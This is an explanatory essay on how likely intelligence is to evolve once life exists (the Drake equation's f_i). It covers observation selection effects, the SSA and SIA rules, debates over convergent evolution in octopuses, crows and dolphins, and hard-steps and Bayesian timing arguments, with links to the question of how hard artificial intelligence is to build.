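# How likely intelligence is to evolve once life exists, and what that implies for the difficulty of AI

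## What f_i measures, and what our own existence says about it

Astronomers use f_i for the fraction of planets with life that go on to produce intelligent beings. Nobody knows its value. Earth is the only planet where anyone has found life, and intelligence evolved here, so the sample is a single success. Estimates range from 1, meaning that intelligence always follows life, to values so small that humans would be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. Since the 1970s, the question of how likely intelligence is to evolve has also figured in arguments about whether engineers can build artificial intelligence.

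The symbol comes from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The equation gives N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals humans could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the rate at which suitable stars form, f_p the fraction of those stars with planets, n_e the number of planets per system that could support life, and L the average number of years for which a civilisation sends out detectable signals. The other three factors describe successive stages. In the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, f_l is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, f_i the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life emerges, and f_c the fraction of civilisations that develop detectable technology. Because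 f_i takes life as given, someone can think the origin of life extremely unlikely and still hold that f_i is close to 1. As *A Quantitative Assessment of Communicating Extra-Terrestrial Intelligent Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2020) points out, f_i also includes planets on which intelligence will appear only in the far future.

### Published values and the meaning of "intelligence"

The Green Bank meeting settled on a value of 1 for f_i. The science writer David Darling says in *Drake Equation* that the attendees were encouraged by John Lilly, a neuroscientist who studied dolphins and claimed that intelligence had arisen twice on Earth. Drake later wrote, in a passage quoted by Discover, that Lilly's reports left the group "totally enthralled", and by the end they were calling themselves the Order of the Dolphin. The high value is still used in *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological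 Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), which takes 1 as its optimistic case for life, intelligence and technology together.

The planetary scientist Pascal Lee gives a much lower value in *N ~ 1*. He adopts 2 × 10^-4, or one in five thousand planets with life, and concludes that humans may be the only advanced civilisation in the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, reject single numbers and use ranges. Baak and Snoek (2026), who rerun the calculation in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, report that the 2018 range for f_i runs from 0.001 to 1, with equal weight on each factor of ten.

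Lee got his figure by dividing the million or so years since *Homo erectus* by the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed. That ratio is the share of Earth's history during which a toolmaking species has existed, which is a different quantity from f_i. If every living planet produced toolmakers after 4.6 billion years, f_i would be 1 and the ratio would be the same. The ratio also depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Lee counts a species as intelligent if it creates new technology. Counting from the first animals with brains, roughly half a billion years ago, would give about 0.1, and counting from the first radio telescopes, less than a century ago, would give about 2 × 10^-8.

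The literature contains all of these definitions. *Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life emerges* (2015), a book chapter, argues that intelligence is continuous across all animal life and that astronomers should revise their notions of f_i accordingly. If learning, memory and tool use are enough, Earth has many intelligent species. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, instead requires a human-like intelligence that can build and operate radio telescopes, because our telescopes can detect only other telescopes. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, likewise requires the ability to transmit signals. This stricter definition already includes f_c, so multiplying by f_c again counts the same step twice. Anyone who instead counts Lilly's dolphins as intelligent must lower f_c, as Darling notes, because a species with flippers is unlikely to build a transmitter.

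Human-level intelligence falls between animal cognition and radio astronomy, and is the general ability that lets a species build science and technology. The dispute over what human existence proves is about intelligence in this sense.

### The observation selection effect

It is tempting to argue that intelligence evolved on the one living planet anyone has examined, and so cannot be very rare. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on what evolution implies for AI engineers, use a pair of hypotheses to bring out the mistake. On *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. On *Hard Intelligence* there is no such path. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one living planet in 10^1000 succeeds. (The observable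 universe has about 2 × 10^22 stars.)

The two hypotheses are very different, but the inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would see the same thing under both. Every civilisation that studies its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places that produced observers can have inhabitants who observe them.

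Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar. Because sonar evolved on Earth, we can sensibly infer that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, we would very probably be living on a planet without it. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because no human could be living on a planet without intelligence.

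### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The dispute over whether the selection effect cancels the evidence entirely centres on two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each observer should reason like someone drawn at random from a reference class, which is the set of observers they count themselves among. Under the additional Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), observers should take their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things equal. Below, "SIA" means the two rules together, as in Shulman and Bostrom.

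Shulman and Bostrom show how they differ with a case called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, each in a separate numbered room, and on tails he creates a thousand. Nobody can see into anyone else's room. If you are one of these people, you understand the whole set-up, and the number on your door is ten or lower, how likely is heads?

Before learning the room number, an SSA user thinks heads and tails equally likely, since everyone starts out not knowing their number whichever way the coin lands. The user then learns that the room is one of the first ten. The probability of this was 1 on heads, because everyone is in those rooms, and 1/100 on tails, because only ten people in a thousand are. Heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

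Under SIA, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before anyone sees their room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After learning it is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

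We can now replace the coin with living planets. Suppose an SSA user takes "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class. Whether Non-hard Intelligence or Hard Intelligence is true, every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The Bayes factor (how many times more probable the data are on one hypothesis than on the other) is therefore 1, so noticing their own existence should not change this person's beliefs about the two hypotheses.

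For an SIA user, the same observation is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. That hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so the odds in its favour go up by a factor of 10^1000. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything else scientists knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, an SIA user should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

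SIA does not push f_i all the way to 1. It favours hypotheses with many observers who share *our* evidence, which includes an old planet and an apparently empty sky. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, fewer civilisations would appear as late as ours did, and another civilisation might have colonised the Earth first. SIA all but excludes Hard Intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it leaves room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

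### The objections to each rule

Many philosophers think that an argument that concludes so much from so little must be wrong somewhere. Their standard objection is the "presumptuous philosopher", who declares that the more populous of two theories of the universe is almost certainly true, whatever astronomers measure. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a version that bears directly on f_i. It applies a rule from Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that behaves much as SIA does in this case. Alice has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing of astronomy. She begins by spreading her belief about the chance that life arises on a suitable planet evenly over many orders of magnitude, and does the same for the chance that observers follow once life exists. Then she takes her own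 existence into account. Its probability is proportional to each of the two chances, which exactly cancels the extra weight she had given to small values. She ends up 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand and, by the same arithmetic, just as sure that observers follow life more than one time in a thousand.

Some defenders of SIA accept such results, and Shulman lists two motives. One is an "experience lottery", in which a radio host tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory on heads, or a hundred on tails. A listener whose phone rings has good reason to favour tails, and doing so is not presumptuous. Under SIA, existing is evidence in the same way as getting the call. One reply is that the listener already existed and might not have been called, whereas merely possible people don't exist to be passed over. The other motive is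 collective betting. If everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails at even odds before seeing a room number, the group loses ten dollars on heads and wins a thousand on tails. That is a good policy. But someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely and cares about the group's total would also choose it, because more money is at stake on tails, so the bets do not settle what anyone should believe.

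SSA has a different weakness. Its answers depend on the reference class, and the rule gives no way to choose one. Shulman and Bostrom concede in a footnote that if the class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA no longer favours heads. The probability of heads drops from 100/101 to 1/2 because of a choice that looks arbitrary. SIA does not have this problem. A wider class gains probability because it contains more observers and loses exactly as much because each one is a smaller part of it.

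Brewer and colleagues reply on behalf of SSA that the choice of reference class makes no difference to substantive conclusions so long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to know what share of the UK population is Welsh. She could regard herself as a random member of the UK population or of the combined population of the UK and North America. The Welsh share of the combined population is the UK's share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Her birth in Wales is evidence for higher values of both, and she learns the same thing about the Welsh share of the UK whichever class she uses. The choice matters only if the class is too small for the question, as it would be if it contained only Alice. By that standard, a class restricted to the first ten rooms is too small for a question about how many rooms there are, and 100/101 stands.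 This seems a good reply as far as it goes, but the argument is intuitive, and Brewer and colleagues leave the formal theory for later work.

### What bare existence does rule out

The same paper gives the most exact statement of how much an SSA user can learn from existing. Let N now stand for the number of sites in the universe where life could arise, and let p be the chance that any one of them produces observers. (So p is the chance of life multiplied by the chance that observers follow it, and f_i corresponds to the second of these.) If the universe ends up with M observers, the probability that one of them is Alice, with exactly her memories, is proportional to M. The probability that a random draw from the M observers then picks Alice is 1/M. The two cancel, and the size of the population drops out. What remains is the condition that there be at least one observer somewhere, which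 has probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

This function is almost flat over most of its range. With a million sites, the number Brewer and colleagues use for illustration, it equals 1 if every site produces observers and 0.99995 if only one in a hundred thousand does, so our existence is almost no evidence for one over the other. At p = 1/N the value is still 0.63. It approaches zero only when p is well below 1/N, reaching 0.01 when p is a hundredth of 1/N.

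If the universe were no bigger than the part we can observe, with something like 10^22 sites, a success rate of one in 10^1000 would make it extremely improbable that anyone exists, and our existence would refute Hard Intelligence under SSA too. The hypothesis is viable only if the universe is vastly larger than that, or infinite. Some cosmological theories do imply an infinite universe, so Hard Intelligence is worth considering, but it depends on cosmology as much as on biology.

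Baak and Snoek reach the same formula from the opposite starting point. They follow Daniel Whitmire, who denies that the selection effect makes our existence uninformative. He argues that we should calculate the probability of a known fact as it stood beforehand. Ten heads in a row, for example, are evidence against a fair coin even though they have already happened. The analogy is imperfect, since a person watching a coin would still exist if it had landed tails. This makes little difference in practice, because Baak and Snoek ask how likely it was that at least one technological civilisation would arise anywhere in the observable universe, not how likely observers were on Earth in particular. Their lower limit on the chance that a habitable planet ever produces a technological species is 2.5 × 10^-24, at 99 percent confidence. Because f_i is one factor in that chance, it must be at least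 as large. Lee's pessimistic estimate is about twenty orders of magnitude above this limit.

### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Someone using SSA can learn more only from facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. The evolution of intelligence is not such a fact, and neither is any step necessary for it. Every civilisation will have the origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems in its history, however improbable they were.

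Traits outside human ancestry, by contrast, can be evidence of how easily they evolve. Suppose, in an example from Shulman and Bostrom, that someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Humans did not need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. The cognition of crows and octopuses can also serve as evidence, because it evolved in lineages separate from our own.

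The other kind of evidence is timing. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved while their planet was still habitable, but it could have evolved early or late in that period. On Earth it took about four-fifths of the time available. Shulman notes that if it had appeared in the first 1 percent, that would have been a strong sign that intelligence is very easy to evolve.

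## Does evolution converge on intelligence?

Separate lineages often evolve similar traits independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Marsupials and placental mammals both produced sabre-toothed carnivores, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks intelligence evolves this way too, so evolution was bound to produce something like a human eventually. Many biologists, however, think human-level intelligence was a fluke.

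### Conway Morris's case

Conway Morris made his name studying the early soft-bodied animals preserved in the Burgess Shale. Stephen Jay Gould used that work in *Wonderful Life* to argue that if the "tape of life" ran again, nothing like humans would appear. Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence in *Life's Solution* (2003). He thinks that only a few biological designs work well and that natural selection keeps finding them from different starting points, which leaves evolution with "surprisingly few choices" (Conway Morris 2010, in *Evolution*). His standard example is the camera eye. It has evolved at least seven times, including once in a jellyfish, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* (2024), a summary of one of his lectures.

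The main theme of Conway Morris's book, quoted by the philosopher Holmes Rolston in *Inevitable Humans* (2005), is that "all the principal properties that characterize humans are convergent". Because Earth will remain habitable for another billion years or so, Conway Morris infers that those properties would eventually have come together even if our ancestors had died out.

Many of his examples concern minds. Crows, like primates, have social play, song and tool-making. Sperm whales and elephants have strikingly similar societies, and the University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024) describes the resemblance as "literally colossal". Leaf-cutter ants farm fungi. He regards dolphins and bonobos as close to the threshold of language, and he thinks that if humans had never left Africa, "our analogues would have strolled out of South America" with tools in their hands. He is still not optimistic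 about meeting aliens, because he believes that planets as suitable as Earth are extremely rare. In the Drake equation, his view combines a high f_i with low values for other terms.

Conway Morris argues that a famous evolutionary fluke in the laboratory hardly mattered to life in general. Richard Lenski's group kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000, one population acquired the ability to feed on citrate. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations responsible were fortuitous, but replies that most other micro-organisms can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes can too, with the help of extra loops of DNA called plasmids.

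That reply works because other microbes supply independent cases, but human-level intelligence has no second case. In *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), the biologist Jerry Coyne calls this the "fatal flaw" in the whole programme. He argues that our intelligence is a one-off, like the elephant's trunk, and that the repeated evolution of eyes cannot show it was inevitable. Conway Morris can answer that the ingredients of intelligence are not one-offs, but their separate appearances in different animals do not tell us how often they all occur in the same one.

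Rolston also doubts some of the supposed examples of convergence. Ants carry leaves to their fungi by instinct, whereas human farmers teach their children which seeds to keep and how to plough. The two look convergent only because we call both "agriculture". This seems right, and the same objection applies to "culture" and "language".

### Mayr and Sagan

Conway Morris titled his chapter on intelligence "The non-prevalence of humanoids?", adding a question mark to the title of a 1964 paper by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. Simpson argued that every species is the product of a long series of particular events, and that extinct species never evolve again. He wrote, "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist" (quoted on daviddarling.info). He considered the search for intelligent aliens a gamble against terrible odds.

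Simpson's argument is sound for *Homo sapiens*, but f_i covers any intelligent species. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed this out in 1995 in an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, first published in a Planetary Society newsletter and reprinted as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). Sagan was looking for the "functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. He argued that there may be many evolutionary pathways to such a creature, and that their combined probability is substantial even though each is unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, since a million independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would give a 63 percent probability that at least one succeeds. But Sagan had no estimate of how many routes there are.

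Mayr responded by counting the lineages that never became intelligent. For two billion years after life began there were only bacteria and their relatives, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none became intelligent. Neither did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi. Animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, but only the chordates led to what he called genuine intelligence, and they did so in only one of about 24 orders of mammals. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed, and only one founded a civilisation. He concluded that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

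Sagan replied that if we can extrapolate from Earth, our example is a planet with a great many species, one of which developed technology well within the lifetime of its star. If we cannot, he argued, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is worthless too. Sagan was right that f_i is a fraction of planets, not species. But the observation selection effect undermines his use of Earth as an example, since any planet where people hold this debate must have produced at least one intelligent species.

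Mayr's failures are still evidence, but weaker than they look. Suppose technological species arise independently of one another, and planets like ours produce an average of λ of them in the time Earth has had. Then the fraction of such planets with at least one is 1 − e^−λ, and the chance that a given technological species is the only one on its planet is e^−λ.

| Average number of technological species (λ) | Planets with at least one | Chance that a technological species has no companions |
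|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Finding no second technological species on Earth is therefore strong evidence against an average of three or more per planet like ours. But it favours extreme rarity over an average of one by a factor of only 2.7, and adding billions more species to Mayr's list would not change that factor. With an average of one, most planets like ours would produce a technological species, and more than a third of those species would still be alone on their planet, as we are.

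### Lineweaver's "Planet of the Apes" argument

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has developed Mayr's side of the debate in most detail. He argues against what he calls the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", the idea that there is an intelligence niche which other species will move into if it is empty. The name comes from the 1968 film in which apes learn to talk, farm and shoot after humans lose the power of speech. When Lineweaver asked Frank Drake for the best evidence for the hypothesis, Drake cited the steady growth of brains in the fossil record.

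That claim rests mainly on the work of Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring skulls. Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. His plot of EQ over the past 200 million years shows a line rising towards humans.

Lineweaver first objects that we chose to plot EQ because we have the highest. Plotting the "nasalization quotient" of an elephant's ancestors would likewise show a trend towards longer noses. Any extreme trait will look like the result of progress if we follow only the lineage that ended up with it. This objection rules out using our own ancestry as evidence of a general trend.

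Lineweaver then notes that most other lineages, including insectivores, prosimians and most monkeys, stayed at about the same EQ after splitting from ours. He infers that there is no general selection pressure for bigger brains. He is probably right, but f_i can be high without one. A planet needs only one lineage to reach human-level intelligence, so the most intelligent species matter here rather than the typical one. On Jerison's plot, EQ did rise in dolphins, birds and the group containing hoofed mammals and carnivores after they split from our line.

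Lineweaver argues that these rises were not truly independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately have been apart for about 500 million of life's 4,000 million years, or roughly 12 percent. Before that, they were a single lineage, accumulating light-sensitive proteins and genetic switches. Humans and dolphins have been apart for only about 2 percent of life's history. He compares them to craftsmen working in one workshop with one set of tools, and points out that aliens would not share that history.

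However, the percentages are a poor measure of independence, which depends on what the last common ancestor already had. By Lineweaver's own figures, the ancestor we share with dolphins had an EQ of about 0.2, so nearly all the enlargement of both brains happened in the final 2 percent. Dolphins did inherit the same toolkit as us, though, so they are evidence only of what can happen once mammals exist. We need more distant relatives for evidence about earlier stages.

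### Octopuses, crows and elephants

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | When their large or complex brains evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Probably within the last 250 million years |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Probably within the last 15 million years or so |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | From about 30 million years ago |
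| Dolphins | About 85 million years ago | From 15 to 20 million years ago |

The dates of the common ancestors of octopuses, crows and elephants come from Shulman and Bostrom, and the date for dolphins from Lineweaver. The last column follows *Children of time* by the palaeontologist Giovanni Mussini (2023).

The octopus is the most telling case. Our last common ancestor with it was a tiny wormlike creature that was also an ancestor of earthworms. It had an extremely primitive nervous system and, Mussini thinks, plausibly no brain. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They solve puzzles and navigate from memory, and at least one species carries shelters around for later use. Cuttlefish, their relatives, will forgo a small reward now for a better one later.

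Crows are roughly as intelligent as apes, although their brains have evolved separately from ours for 300 million years. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In the wild, New Caledonian crows make probes from twigs and leaves, and they learn the designs from one another. Regional variations suggest that the birds have improved on older designs. Parrots are about as capable as crows. Elephants break off branches to swat flies, have a good sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

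Bird intelligence may not have evolved entirely independently of mammal intelligence. Parrots and crows each evolved a much larger wulst, a brain region that supports tool use and other higher functions. Mussini describes the wulst as the homologue of the mammalian neocortex, meaning that both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. On that view, birds and mammals enlarged their brains separately but started with some of the same material. This is much less of a problem for octopus brains, although octopuses and humans do have neurons in common.

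### Dolphins and isolated continents

Lineweaver's two further arguments concern what intelligent animals have failed to do. One is that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years and have built no radio telescopes. This shows that a high EQ is not enough to produce such technology. But dolphins live underwater and have no hands, as he acknowledges, so their failure is weak evidence about crows, elephants or monkeys, which can all handle objects.

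Lineweaver's other argument, reported in Mullen's *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes* (2008), concerns continental drift. New Zealand, Madagascar, India, Australia and South America were separate experiments in evolution, lasting from 10 million to about 100 million years. The human brain took only two or three million years to outgrow those of other apes. Yet he says evolution didn't produce anything more human-like on any of these land masses than what was there at the start.

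This is his best evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, the two or three million years began with an ape, and no isolated continent had apes. Second, clever animals evolved repeatedly on the isolated continents, and some may have become more human-like, although none became engineers. New Zealand has the kea, a parrot that solves puzzles at least as well as New Caledonian crows and has used sticks to set off baited traps. South America has capuchin monkeys, which crack food open with stones and pass on the technique. Their ancestors split from Old World monkeys more than 36 million years ago, so South America was not cut off from our relatives for the full 100 million years that Lineweaver gives it.

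### Whether humans shut out their rivals

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to evolve human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so. This could explain why Earth has only one such species, even if human-level intelligence is easy to evolve from a crow or an elephant. Humans have caused mass extinctions, all other hominids have disappeared, and we firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If this is what usually happens, most civilisations will have no other intelligent species on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily. Sagan had made a similar point about the Aztecs, who might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. Lineweaver argues that heads are a fluke because they evolved only once, but concedes that animals with heads may have prevented other lineages from evolving them.

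Neanderthals are the closest known rivals to modern humans. They split from our line more than 430,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours, controlled fire, and made ornaments and composite tools. They are poor evidence of convergence because they inherited almost everything from ancestors they shared with us, but their extinction does show that a close competitor can die out.

Preemption also makes the table of probabilities above less reliable, because the table is based on the assumption that technological species arise independently. If the first one always prevents others from arising, every technological species will be alone on its planet, and we can learn nothing about the average from finding ourselves alone. We could still learn something from how late the first one appeared.

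Lineweaver's students have suggested to him that humans are "just the first." He answers that if other species were following us, we should be able to see them making progress. He says zoologists would deny that the smartest animal on some other continent is any closer to building a radio telescope than it was 50 million years ago.

### How recently clever animals appeared

The fossil evidence Mussini has assembled suggests that evolution does converge on intelligence. He treats cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the techniques of the last, as the ability that made civilisation possible. Only humans have it in open-ended form, but it depends on general intelligence, social living, tool use and socially transmitted habits, which have evolved together at least eight times: in octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World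 monkeys, and New World monkeys. This partly answers the objection that Conway Morris's ingredients are scattered among different animals. Mussini estimates that all eight cases fall within roughly the last 100 million years, after more than 400 million years of animal life without any.

The dates also provide an answer to one of Lineweaver's rhetorical questions: if there is an intelligence niche, who occupied it 500 million years ago, jellyfish? Mussini replies that nothing alive then was remotely close to filling it. Even the troodontids, which lived much later and had the largest brains for their size of any dinosaurs, had EQs like those of ostriches and chickens.

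His explanation requires no general pressure towards intelligence. If each lineage's intelligence drifts up or down at random but cannot fall below zero, the lineages spread out over time, and the highest values rise even though most lineages stay low. If the number of lineages also grows exponentially, an extreme result becomes more likely. This would produce the pattern Lineweaver observed, in which most lineages stay flat and a few climb.

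The model has its own problems. Palaeontologists dispute whether the number of species has grown exponentially, and some attribute the pattern to uneven sampling of fossils. Mussini also reproduces a curve on which the highest EQ doubles about every 50 million years, but its most recent points include *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so Lineweaver's objection about elephants' noses fully applies. Crows, dolphins and elephants are much better evidence, because their separate lineages don't lead to us.

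Mussini argues that the last stage was also easy. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago, whereas earlier transitions were hundreds of millions of years apart. He concludes that almost every planet with animals will eventually produce a technological species, and that humans are probably not the last such species on Earth.

Mussini's conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. An improbable event can still happen quickly, and if this one had not happened, we would not be here to measure how long it took. The selection effect requires us to leave out our own lineage, and none of the seven other groups that reached the starting point has gone further. They may need more time, since most have had only tens of millions of years, or they may lack something very rare. Even if Mussini is right, his fraction is not f_i, because it starts from planets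 that already have animals. If complex cells or multicellular bodies hardly ever evolve, f_i is tiny no matter how often animals become intelligent.

### Which part of the path convergence covers

Convergence is most directly relevant to the evolution of animals like crows and octopuses from their wormlike ancestor. Clever animals evolved from that ancestor several times, mostly in lineages that did not need to become clever for us to exist, so the selection effect cannot explain the repetition. For someone who reasons by SSA, this is good evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals did not take an enormous stroke of luck.

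Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. A great barrier may separate the abilities of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses from our own, and only our ancestors crossed it. Or the common ancestor of these animals and humans may have had an unusually extensible type of nervous system, which all its descendants inherited but which exists on almost no other planet.

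The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies look very different, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. In the same way, some equally obscure feature of early neurons may have made every later brain possible, and evolving it may have taken extraordinary luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so there is no second origin to compare with ours.

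## What the timing of human evolution implies

When an evolutionary step is known to have happened only once, its date can still give weak evidence of how likely it was. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans. Human-level intelligence took roughly another four billion years, and in about one billion more the brightening Sun will kill the plants that animals depend on. The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to argue that such a late arrival means intelligence is rare.

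### Carter's argument

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared two lengths of time. One is the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours, which nobody knows. The other is the time available, which he took to be the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years. His argument has four parts:

1. Evolution's typical time depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime on nuclear physics. Nothing connects them, so it would be a coincidence if they were about equal. One is probably far longer than the other.
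2. If evolution's typical time were far shorter, we should find ourselves on a young planet. In fact the Sun is about halfway through its life.
3. If evolution's typical time were far longer, most planets would run out of time. On the few that succeeded, intelligence would still have evolved before the star died, most probably after a good part of its life had passed. We observe just that.
4. So evolution's typical time is probably far longer than the time available, and very few planets like Earth ever produce intelligence.

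The third part relies on the observation selection effect. The second part assumes that nothing held evolution back for billions of years. Carter wrote that he could hardly think of anything that might have, but geologists have since suggested several possibilities.

### Hard steps

Carter supposed that a few transitions account for nearly all of the difficulty. A hard step is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable window, the period during which the planet can support the kind of life in question. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson uses an example about locks to explain how such steps behave. The filter of the title is whatever stops nearly all dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread through space.

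Suppose you have one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, and you will open all five in time only about once in ten thousand attempts. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in the successful attempts.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
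| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times as hard as the one before it, yet both take the same time on successful attempts, because a very hard lock that opens within the hour is about equally likely to open at any moment in it.

The same reasoning gives formulas for evolution. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that step i has a small constant chance λ_i of happening per unit of time. The probability of completing them all by time t is approximately

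λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_n × t^n / n!

so it grows as t^n. On planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are like n points scattered at random along the window. If the window has length T, the points divide it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the expected time left over at the end is T/(n + 1). At least L is left over if all n points fall in the first T − L, which has probability (1 − L/T)^n.

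Suppose the window lasts 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain. With seven hard steps, the chance of having at least that much time left is 0.8^7, or 21 percent. Other numbers of steps also fit:

| Hard steps (n) | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |

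Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps because he thought that half of Earth's habitable period remained. When climate models cut the remaining time to about a billion years, estimates of the number of steps rose to four to six. They may have to come down again, since the biosphere could last up to 1.8 billion more years according to a 2024 estimate. That would fit best with two or three steps.

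None of these calculations shows how hard the steps are. Suppose four hard steps follow the origin of life. If each step takes, on average, ten times as long as the window, life completes all four on about four in a million living planets. If each takes a million times as long, it does so on about four in 10^26. The inhabitants of the successful planets would find the same kind of fossil record in both cases, although f_i differs by twenty orders of magnitude.

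### Kipping's 3:2 odds

The astronomer David Kipping asked how strongly the dates support rare intelligence. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life’s Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats Earth's history as two successive processes. Life arises at one constant rate, and once it exists, intelligence arises at another. Both must happen within the window, and Kipping corrects for the fact that nobody could observe a planet where they did not. A process with rate λ corresponds to a fraction

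f = 1 − e^(−λT)

which is the share of re-runs of Earth's history in which it would succeed at least once. For intelligence, f is roughly f_i for planets just like Earth.

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a distribution of belief before seeing the data. Earlier researchers gave equal probability to each order of magnitude of λ, but Kipping shows that the answer then depends on the lowest rate they choose to allow. He instead uses the Jeffreys prior, which comes from a standard rule for choosing a prior when little is known. Here it is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which is symmetric between success and failure and gives extra weight to values of f near 0 and 1, since the laws of nature are unlikely to be tuned so that about half of all re-runs succeed.

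Kipping sets T at 5.304 billion years, from the first evidence of oceans to the expected end of plant life 0.9 billion years from now. Life must have begun before its earliest traces. These date from 0.304 billion years into this window if a disputed carbon signature in zircon crystals is biological, or from 0.939 billion if only undisputed microfossils count. Intelligence appears at the present day, 4.404 billion years into the window.

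Kipping then calculates Bayes factors for slow intelligence. With the Jeffreys prior, they are 1.64 for the earlier date of life and 1.57 for the later one. With a uniform prior on f, they are 1.47 and 1.42. He summarises them as 3:2 odds that intelligence would rarely re-emerge.

The ratio compares the limit in which the rate at which intelligence evolves approaches zero with the average over all rates, including slow ones. It therefore does not mean that intelligence has a 60 percent chance of being rare. Kipping could not usefully compare the slow limit with the fast one, because the fast limit has a likelihood of zero. If intelligence typically evolved almost at once, it would not have taken billions of years here.

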